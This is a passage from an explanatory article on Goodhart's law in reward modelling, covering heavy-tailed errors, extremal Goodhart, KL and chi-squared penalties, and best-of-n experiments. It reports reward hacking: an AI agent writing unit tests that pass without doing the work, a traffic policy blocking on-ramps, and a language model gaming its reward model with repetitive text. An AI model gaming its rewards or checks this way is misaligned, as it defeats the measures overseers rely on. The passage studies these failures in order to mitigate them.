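Selecting harder and harder on U eventually gives an option no better, on average, than one chosen at random, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without bound as the threshold rises.

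*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) looks at best-of-n on problems whose answers are either right or wrong. The program picks a correct answer only if the top-scoring correct answer outscores the top-scoring incorrect one. If incorrect answers have the heavier tail of scores, a large enough batch will contain an incorrect answer that outscores every correct one.

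Gui and colleagues analyze cases where V has an upper limit, as a vote share does. With normal errors, the expected V of the pick approaches the maximum as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off between the average and the maximum. With Student-t errors, whose tails are heavier, it returns to the average. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, results rose and then fell for the heaviest-tailed Student-t errors but were still rising for the lightest, although in theory they must eventually fall. A higher correlation between U and V delays the fall but doesn't prevent it.

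*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) offers a rough guide to how much selection is safe at a given correlation between scores and true values. The guide is for errors that follow a power law, meaning that their density falls as a fixed power of their size. With a correlation of 0.99, the paper advises against selecting fewer than the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The guide can be much too strict, though. When true values also followed a power law, with a lighter tail than the errors, the harmful effect began only around the top one in four million. When true values have the heavier tail, extreme scores become excellent evidence of extreme value.

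All of these limits assume that the error is independent of V. Without that assumption, even light-tailed errors can erase the benefit of selection. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the model makes normally distributed errors only on plans with V between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of V, but the highest scores all go to plans in that range, so the expected V of the selected plan returns to zero. Gui and colleagues show that if normal errors are most variable for the worst options, best-of-n can do worse than a random pick. One simulated model whose best-of-n results declined in this way still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

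Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. When V and X are jointly normal and V has the larger variance, selecting on U still raises V without limit, and the dependence affects only the rate. If V has a variance of 4 and X a variance of 1, each extra point of U brings 0.8 points of V when the two are independent, about 0.7 when their covariance is 1, and a full point when it is −1. Their heavy-tailed example is worse than catastrophic Goodhart because large errors tend to accompany low values, so V falls past its average to its minimum. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Judging the danger therefore requires knowing which options the large errors favor, as well as how heavy the tail is.

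### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train a language model on a reward model usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, to keep the outputs similar to the original's. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards of the original model's outputs are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. This result doesn't require the reward model's error to be independent of the true value.

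The construction moves a little probability to outputs with enormous scores. Suppose the original model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could exceed 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, where the original does so once in a billion. This adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original. Another policy could add the same 15 points by exceeding one million in one output per 100,000, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so if V is light-tailed, average V hardly changes.

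The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing under an ordinary penalty, which could allow V to grow as well. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL divergence. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent, relaxing the penalty lets V rise without limit.

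Although the second policy has the lower KL divergence, its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, compared with about 100,000 for the first. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the logarithm of one plus chi-squared divergence. The paper proves that this penalty limits how far the reward can rise, for a class of heavy-tailed rewards that excludes power laws. In its experiments, the penalty also kept the proxy reward closer to the true reward than a KL penalty did.

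Capping the reward may also help, because a tiny chance of an enormous score then adds almost nothing to the average. But if all the samples score below the cap, best-of-n still picks the same one, because it uses only the ranks of the scores.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, built on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot were approximately normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The researchers also searched for strings that the model would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so the search found nothing like the enormous scores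 at low KL divergence that the theorem describes.

This is evidence that U has light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that the error does too. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives another reason for caution. A standard method fits a shape parameter to the scores above a high threshold, and the parameter is positive for heavy tails and zero for exponential ones. When the parameter is near zero, an estimate from the top 1% of 16,000 scores has a standard error of about 0.08. A Student-t distribution with ten degrees of freedom has a shape parameter of 0.1, so a sample of that size could barely distinguish it from a light-tailed distribution.

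Some of this research uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. It estimates the tail of the scores separately for each prompt and selects more cautiously when that tail is heavy. The method improved results on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, but it does not measure whether errors are heavy-tailed in Kwa's sense.

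Gao and colleagues had found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers the true reward. Independent, light-tailed errors would not produce that decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors of real reward models depend on V, because selecting for high error may also select for features that people dislike. On present evidence, this dependence looks like a more pressing problem than heavy tails.

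### Does regression to the mean belong under Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart does not deserve the name. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability, so the tallest person is unlikely to be the best player. But if people of seven feet are still better on average than people of six foot three, the relationship between height and ability has not collapsed, and height is as good a guide at the top of the range as elsewhere. *Some Comments* would reserve the name for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure, though it grants that people may underestimate how large that error becomes at the extremes.

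Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, take the opposite view. They call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because any inexact measure must diverge from the goal in the tail. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, so whether the normal model shows one depends on which relationship they mean. With equal variances, the correlation between U and V is 0.71 across all plans but only about 0.30 among the top 1%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation goes to zero, very slowly, as selection tightens. However high the score, though, each extra point of U still corresponds to half a point more of V on average.

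The half-point matters more than the correlation to someone deciding whether to keep selecting, and that favors the critic. The better argument for including regressional effects is practical. The equation U = V + X describes both the harmless case and the catastrophic one, which differ in rare errors that a test on ordinary plans may never sample. A city whose winning plans fall short of their scores can't tell from the shortfall alone which case it is in.

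## Searching beyond the tested range: extremal Goodhart

Height is an advantage in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, would have struggled to play. He grew that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant uses his case to illustrate extremal Goodhart, in which a search for very high scores reaches options so unlike ordinary ones that the score stops tracking the goal. Regressional error affects all kinds of options, including those on which developers tested the score, whereas extremal error appears when a search reaches options that were rare or absent in the tests.

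Developers fit U to options that people commonly propose. Training can correct an error only if the data contain options that reveal it, so where there are no data, U depends on the form the developers chose for the model. If U is still rising at the edge of the tested range, a search for the maximum will go beyond that range. There, U will be too low for some options and too high for others, and the search tends to select the ones it overrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in language models. Strong optimization pushes a model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

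### A lake that grows too large

Let x be the area, in hectares, of the permanent lake in one of the city's reservoir parks. Let V be the change in the plan's vote share, in percentage points, compared with the same park without a lake. Suppose that the true value, which balances the lake's appeal against the storage space it takes up, is

$$V = x - \frac{x^2}{20}$$

Firms have only submitted lakes of up to 2 hectares. Over that range V is almost a straight line, and the developers' model has learned U = x.

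| Lake (hectares) | U | V | Error (U − V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | −15 | 45 |

On submitted plans, the model's error never exceeds 0.2 points, and it ranks every pair correctly. If lake sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 2 hectares, the correlation between U and V is 0.9996. A filter that accepts the higher-scoring half of the plans raises the average V from 0.93 to 1.38. Best-of-n is also safe, because no draft has a lake larger than 2 hectares, however many the program scores.

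By contrast, a search that can enlarge the lake gains one point of U for every extra hectare, so it continues past 10 hectares, where V peaks, without any sign that something has changed. If the site has room for 30 hectares, the search returns a 30-hectare lake that loses the plan 15 points of V. The density-ratio bound does not limit this loss, because firms never submit such lakes and k is therefore infinite.

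Staying inside the tested range also has a drawback, because the filter can never find a lake worth more than 1.8 points, while the best possible lake is worth 5. An unfamiliar plan isn't necessarily bad, and a city that rejects every unfamiliar plan gives up most of the available gain.

Greater accuracy on ordinary plans doesn't solve the problem. The straight line that best fits the submitted plans is roughly U = 0.03 + 0.9x, and its largest error on them is 0.03 points, a sixth of the original model's. But the line keeps rising as x increases, so the search still returns the 30-hectare lake, now with a score of 27.

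The developers could instead fit a curve, but the data would barely show the bend. Suppose panel verdicts scatter around V with a standard deviation of five points. For the estimated curvature to be twice its standard error, the developers would need verdicts on about 450,000 plans with lakes between 0 and 2 hectares. If they deliberately included unusual plans, so that the lakes ranged from 0 to 20 hectares, about 45 plans would be enough.

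### Too simple a model, or a different regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In the first, model insufficiency, a single rule connects an option's features to its value everywhere, but the model is too simple to capture it. The lake is an example. They note that this form often occurs in machine learning when someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region. Selection then moves toward regions where those terms are large.

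In the second form, change in regime, a different rule applies in the extreme region. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer (the lowest part of the atmosphere, where the ground affects the wind). Someone could learn the relationship perfectly within the layer and still be wrong above it.

The two forms need different remedies. When the model is insufficient, a more flexible one and very precise data from the ordinary range could in principle reveal the error, though the 450,000 plans show how impractical that can be. When the regime changes, ordinary data contain no trace of the new rule, so the developers have to know about the boundary from another source, such as physics or engineering, or collect data from beyond it.

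### When the edge of the possible decides

Garrabrant also gives an example in which every option comes from the base distribution. U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, but only points within a certain distance of the center are possible. The limit might represent a fixed budget, where money spent on raising the model's score can't also be spent on what residents need.

To put numbers on the example, let U and V each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and remove every point more than 3 units from the center. This removes under 3% of the points and lowers the correlation only to about 0.77. The effect on best-of-n is much larger:

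| Drafts (n) | Expected V of the pick without the limit | Expected V of the pick with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

Without the limit, the example is ordinary regressional Goodhart, and V keeps rising as the number of drafts grows. With the limit, U² + V² can't exceed 9, so a plan with a score close to 3 must have a V close to 0. As the number of drafts grows, the winning score gets closer to 3, and V falls back toward the average. The correlation between U and V determines which plan wins at first, but eventually the shape of the boundary does.

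The decline would be easy to miss in testing because the average V of plans with a given score begins to fall only in the top 0.8% of scores. It is also slow, because random drafts rarely land near the edge. A search that builds its own plans could go directly to the edge.

### A geometric account of reinforcement learning

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) found in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that boundaries play a similar role when an agent learns by trial and error. They describe a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-faced solid, usually in many dimensions. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's total reward depends on how far its point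 lies in that direction. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two disagree. At an angle of zero, they rank all policies identically.

Training on the proxy roughly follows the path along which the proxy rises fastest. Inside the polytope, this path runs straight in the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it turns to follow the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward. The path turns again at each further face, and each turn may start a new decline. The true reward falls, even though neither reward function has changed, because the steps that would have raised both are no longer available.

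Karwowski and colleagues trained policies in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy became stronger. The decline was less likely when the angle between the proxy and true rewards was small.

They also derived a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the developers are confident that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the path has turned by an angle φ away from the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its unobstructed rate. Every true reward within θ of the proxy keeps rising as long as φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ being greater than sin θ. Training should therefore stop when

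$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved in the polytope}} < \sin\theta \times (\text{the unobstructed rate})$$

If θ is 30 degrees, the developers should stop once the proxy rises at less than half its unobstructed rate.

The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss is this large because the rule guards against the worst reward function within θ, even though reward under most of the others would have kept rising. The guarantee also fails if the true angle is larger than θ, and developers who judge the angle from ordinary options alone could badly underestimate it. In the lake example, the model's almost perfect correlation on submitted plans would lead them to estimate an angle close to zero.

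*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximizes a proxy based only on outcomes. It proves that, under certain conditions, the outcome is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behavior is safe under the same conditions. A humanoid robot with random controls falls over, but an extremely capable one could rearrange the world to suit its faulty objective. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and gives valuable outcomes, as stopping at 10 hectares would in the lake example.

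This conclusion depends largely on the definition of catastrophe and the conditions behind it. Marklund and colleagues have in mind a world where nearly all outcomes are close to worthless and maximizing an arbitrary objective does far more harm than acting at random. That seems plausible for an agent that can reshape its whole environment, but less so for a search over reservoir designs, where engineering limits rule out most disasters.

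### "Quality and quality"

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) describe an example from an earlier generation of language models in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the reference. The small reward model had learned from pairs of answers that the language model wrote before this training began.

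One prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. After extreme training, the language model's answer named no company. It began with a vague remark about evaluating donations, then discussed the need for transparency and integrity, and then became repetitive, with phrases like "ensure quality and quality and ensure compliance and ensure quality and quality". The small reward model scored this answer 7.1, and the reference model scored it −0.9. The language model had probably written nothing like it before the training, so the small reward model had no data to teach it that such repetition is bad.

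This is a single answer, which Yang and colleagues chose because it was extreme. More recent failures can be less obvious. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model earned rewards for meeting written criteria on medical questions. Its reference score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the score it was trained on kept rising to 72%.

### Telling extremal from regressional error

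More search still helps on average when the error is regressional noise, such as the normal errors discussed earlier, but it can reverse the gain when the error is extremal. Shrinking the scores toward the mean can't prevent that reversal, and in the lake example, hardly any shrinking would seem necessary based on the submitted plans.

Since the gap between U and V can't distinguish the two, the city has to measure V directly at several strengths of search. A panel could judge the winners from batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 drafts, and some plans from an unrestricted search. If V keeps rising but lags behind U, the pattern is regressional. If V falls, light-tailed noise that is independent of V can't be the explanation. Heavy-tailed noise still could be, and the winning plans may help show whether it is. An extremal error would tend to produce winners that share an odd feature, such as an enormous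 lake, while random errors would produce winners with little in common.

Gui and colleagues give this test a firmer basis for best-of-n. They prove that the curve of the average result against n can't have more peaks and troughs than the curve of average true value against score rank. If the second curve has a single peak, the city can safely stop at the first batch size where another draft no longer improves the average result.

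Gui and colleagues then examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. In six of them, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. They used half the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. In those six cases, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with best-of-32.

Another approach is to penalize unfamiliar answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, so they subtracted its prediction error from the answer's score. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy without the penalty fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at 512 answers. With the penalty, it fell only from 82.6% to 81.1%. On a set of hard reasoning tasks,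 accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% without the penalty and from 18.5% to 11.0% with it.

These results are consistent with unfamiliar answers causing much of the damage, but another explanation is possible. On the hard reasoning tasks, picking the most familiar-looking of 512 answers without using the reward model got 22.1% right, twice as many as the combined method. Familiar-looking answers may be more likely to be correct, in which case the penalty would help even if the reward model's errors were unrelated to unfamiliarity.

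### Causal and adversarial Goodhart

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes an option to raise its score instead of choosing among existing options. Suppose firms that study a site carefully also tend to produce better drawings. A filter that favors good drawings will tend to favor good plans, but a search that adds good drawings to a bad plan will raise U and leave V unchanged. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a similar example from programming. Unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, usually accompany careful work, but an AI agent can write tests that pass without doing that work. Garrabrant notes that causal Goodhart disappears when people only choose among options, so filtering, ranking and best-of-n avoid it as long as nobody prepares the options with the score in mind. An intervention can also change a relationship that the model had captured correctly.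 In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, building many windmills in one area can slow the wind enough to invalidate the model that recommended the site.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where people exploit a score for purposes they already had from cases where the score's user has changed their purposes by offering an incentive. Their example of the second is the story that a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed them. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category, and an adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms. A firm that makes its money from large dams might learn that the model gives lakes high scores and surround an oversized dam with them. This can mislead even an official who reads the score of a single plan. Once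 firms write their plans to score well on the model, the base distribution changes and the analysts' error rate no longer applies.

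## Experiments with reward models as rankers and as training targets

Testing a value model at many strengths of search is expensive if every measurement of V requires a panel of residents. Gao and colleagues faced the same problem with reward models in 2022 and used a large reward model in place of human raters. Most later experiments follow their design.

### The gold-model experiment

The researchers called the stand-in the "gold" model. It had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its score as the true value of an answer. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90,000 of these choices to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter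 language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and set the original's average score to zero. The gold scores then closely followed two curves:

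$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of α and β differ between the two methods and vary with the proxy. Roughly, α measures how much true value the optimization gains per unit of distance, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start because its slope is infinite there. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

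The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Doubling the distance quadruples the KL divergence, which takes many more answers. If the gold score peaks with 10 answers, the program has to draw about 740 to lose the whole gain. If it peaks with 100, the program has to draw about 5 million. In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

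Reinforcement learning reaches large KL divergences more easily than best-of-n does. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, so compute limits best-of-n much more than it limits training.

At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning gained less than best-of-n and did less damage. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a wider gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score. A developer who knew when to stop would therefore have done better in this experiment by training on the proxy than by ranking with it.

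Larger proxies did better in both uses. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy, and β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, so the curves for larger proxies peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons brought no improvement.

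There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons held up equally well under best-of-1,000 selection, whether their accuracy came from size or from data. If so, a test on ordinary answers gives some indication of how much selection a proxy can withstand, at least among proxies built in the same way. The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the smaller one because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

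"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the eventual decline to extremal Goodhart. It treats adversarial effects as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and it warns that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

### When more samples start to hurt

For some tasks, researchers can replace the gold model with an answer key. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers to each question in several tests, including grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH). They compared best-of-8,192 with their own corrected rule. The table shows the change in accuracy for the language model Mistral-7B, relative to a single answer.

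| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, corrected rule | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With the weakest reward model, selecting from many answers gave worse results than not selecting. The other three still produced large gains when selecting from thousands of answers. This supports Gao and colleagues' finding that better reward models withstand more optimization, and it shows that quality doesn't always decline, even with as many answers as a developer is likely to draw.

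The corrected rule limits how much more likely any answer can become. It discards answers that score below a cut-off λ and multiplies the probability of every other answer by (U − λ)/b, where U is the answer's score. A larger b makes the rule more cautious, and the program sets λ so that the multipliers average 1. If scores run from 0 to 1 and b is 0.05, no answer can become more than about 20 times as likely, however many answers the program draws. This rule maximizes the average score minus a chi-squared penalty. Under a KL penalty, the multiplier would grow exponentially with the score.

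The caution helps when the reward model is poor but can hurt when it is good, as the results for ArmoRM on GSM8K show. The comparison also somewhat favors the corrected rule, because Huang and colleagues tuned b but fixed the number of answers for best-of-n at 8,192. They found that best-of-n with a well-chosen n did about as well as the corrected rule. Their theory predicts this for tests where answers are only right or wrong, and they expect the corrected rule to have a larger advantage where correct answers also differ in quality.

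Choosing how many answers to draw is difficult without the answer key. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, the best number grows only as the two-thirds power of the inverse of the reward model's typical error, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Reducing that error to a tenth would make the best number about 4.6 times as large.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which further optimization lowers the true reward. Drawing slightly more than n answers moves probability from score ranks below e^(−1/n) to ranks above it. With 50 answers, the dividing line is the 98th percentile. Drawing more answers stops helping when answers above the line are, after weighting, no better than those below it. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this point from a sample of answers that have both proxy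 and true scores.

The first experiment tested the idea on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with a proxy that equaled the true reward except in the top few percent of scores, where the relationship was reversed. It included a softer form of best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. When only the top 5% of scores were reversed, a well-tuned version of this rule achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. In a second experiment, with trained 44-million-parameter proxies and a separate gold model, the tuned rules again reached the peak in gold reward and avoided the decline after it. When a proxy always conflicted with the gold model, the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

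As n grows, the winning plan's average true reward has at most one turning point if average true reward has a single peak across the score ranks, which is the condition that Gui and colleagues use. Khalaf and colleagues state that this holds whatever the true reward looks like, which is too general. Suppose a panel would approve only the plans between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the model's scores and those in the top 0.1%. The chance that it approves the winning plan rises from about 40% for a single plan to 61% for best-of-3, falls to about 5% for best-of-50, and rises again to 63% for best-of-1,000. A city that tunes n on a small sample needs some reason to believe the single-peak condition holds.

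### A good ranker can be a poor training target

In theory, ranking can imitate training very closely. Khalaf and colleagues considered a program that draws a random number of answers, one more than a Poisson-distributed count, and keeps the best. If the scores are evenly distributed, this method needs at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence than the ideal result of KL-penalized training to reach the same average score. However, real training changes the language model a little at a time, in response to scores for answers the changing model has just written, rather than jumping straight to that ideal.

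*RewardBench 2* introduces a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. The researchers also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to each question in seven other tests. The models' benchmark scores correlated with their best-of-16 results at 0.87.

They then used 17 reward models as training targets for Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows four of the 17 reward models. Its two results columns average different sets of tests, so scores are only comparable within a column.

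| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama, two datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, same two datasets | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, one dataset, high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The best ranker of the 17 reward models produced almost no improvement as a training target. A reward model with the same data and settings, but built on a relative of the language model being trained, raised the average score by more than six points, and so did a much less accurate reward model. Excluding three reward models that the researchers deliberately made bad, the correlation between benchmark score and trained result across the other 14 is about −0.7, compared with about +0.7 for best-of-16. The negative correlation isn't a general law, because the sample is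 small and includes reward models with mismatched origins or training prompts. But the results do show that accuracy alone can't identify a good training target.

The results come from the best checkpoint of each run, so overoptimization late in training can't explain why the mismatched reward models did little to improve this language model. They may have failed partly because reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. *RewardBench 2* documents this tendency but doesn't establish that it caused the poor training results. Among the well-matched reward models, differences in accuracy hardly mattered, and benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all led to averages of about 60 after training.

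An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), had found that the top reward models' scores on the first version of RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. Developers had probably learned to do well on that benchmark, which would make the benchmark itself a target. *RewardBench 2* offers another explanation, since it found that mismatched reward models had the same effect on several benchmarks.

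For the city, this means a value model that reliably picks the best of 16 drafts may still be a poor reward for training the drafting model. The analysts would need to test it as a training reward, starting from the language model they plan to train. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of taking the finished reward model.

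### Keeping a trained policy near its starting point

Gao and colleagues found that the usual KL penalty on training acted much like early stopping. It ended the run at a lower KL divergence but didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking occurs when the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is stricter than Khalaf and colleagues' hacking threshold. On Gao and colleagues' curves, a policy passes that threshold when true reward peaks, but it meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition only after it has lost all the true reward it gained over the base policy.

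One of their test environments simulates traffic in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well under normal driving, but a policy trained on the proxy learned to block the highway on-ramps. Cars already on the highway moved quickly, while cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

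Their main theorem limits how badly such training can go. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

$$\text{gain in } V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in } U - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy. With a correlation of 0.9 and a divergence of 1, any proxy gain above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. With a divergence of 100, the proxy gain has to exceed 4.4. The theorem offers no guarantee for a policy that does things the base policy never does, such as blocking a ramp forever.

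The divergence here compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. The usual penalty in language-model training compares only the choices they would make in a given situation, so it can miss small differences that add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step and still look similar to the base policy, but over time the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

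Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of penalty in five environments, including a simulated pandemic and a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward, with each penalty at its best strength. Higher numbers are better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | Best chi-squared penalty |
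|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Policies trained without a penalty did worse than the base policy in every environment. Adding some penalty made the most difference, but the choice of penalty also mattered considerably in the multi-step simulations. In the chatbot experiment, the difference between the KL and chi-squared penalties was smaller than the spread between repeated KL runs. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on how often the policy reached each situation scored −10.24, slightly better than any chi-squared penalty.

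Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies directly on the true reward, to see how much improvement was possible. Policies trained with the best chi-squared penalty achieved 84% of that improvement in traffic and 86% in blood sugar control, but only 16% in the pandemic simulation. Staying close to the base policy prevents much of the possible improvement when the best policies are very different from it.

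For each penalty, these results use a strength chosen with knowledge of the true reward, which a real developer wouldn't have. The theory suggests a strength based on the correlation r, and the chi-squared penalties worked well over a wider range of strengths. The runs without a penalty weren't stopped at their best point, so stopping them at the right time might have given part of the same benefit.

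### Updating the reward model during training

Instead of holding the policy back, developers can collect new human judgments on its latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model at each stage, the gold score becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

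At the distance where a single run would peak, ten stages would give about 3.3 times the gain of one. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, neither of which the experiment tested. The formula also can't hold for an unlimited number of stages, because the gain it predicts would grow without limit.

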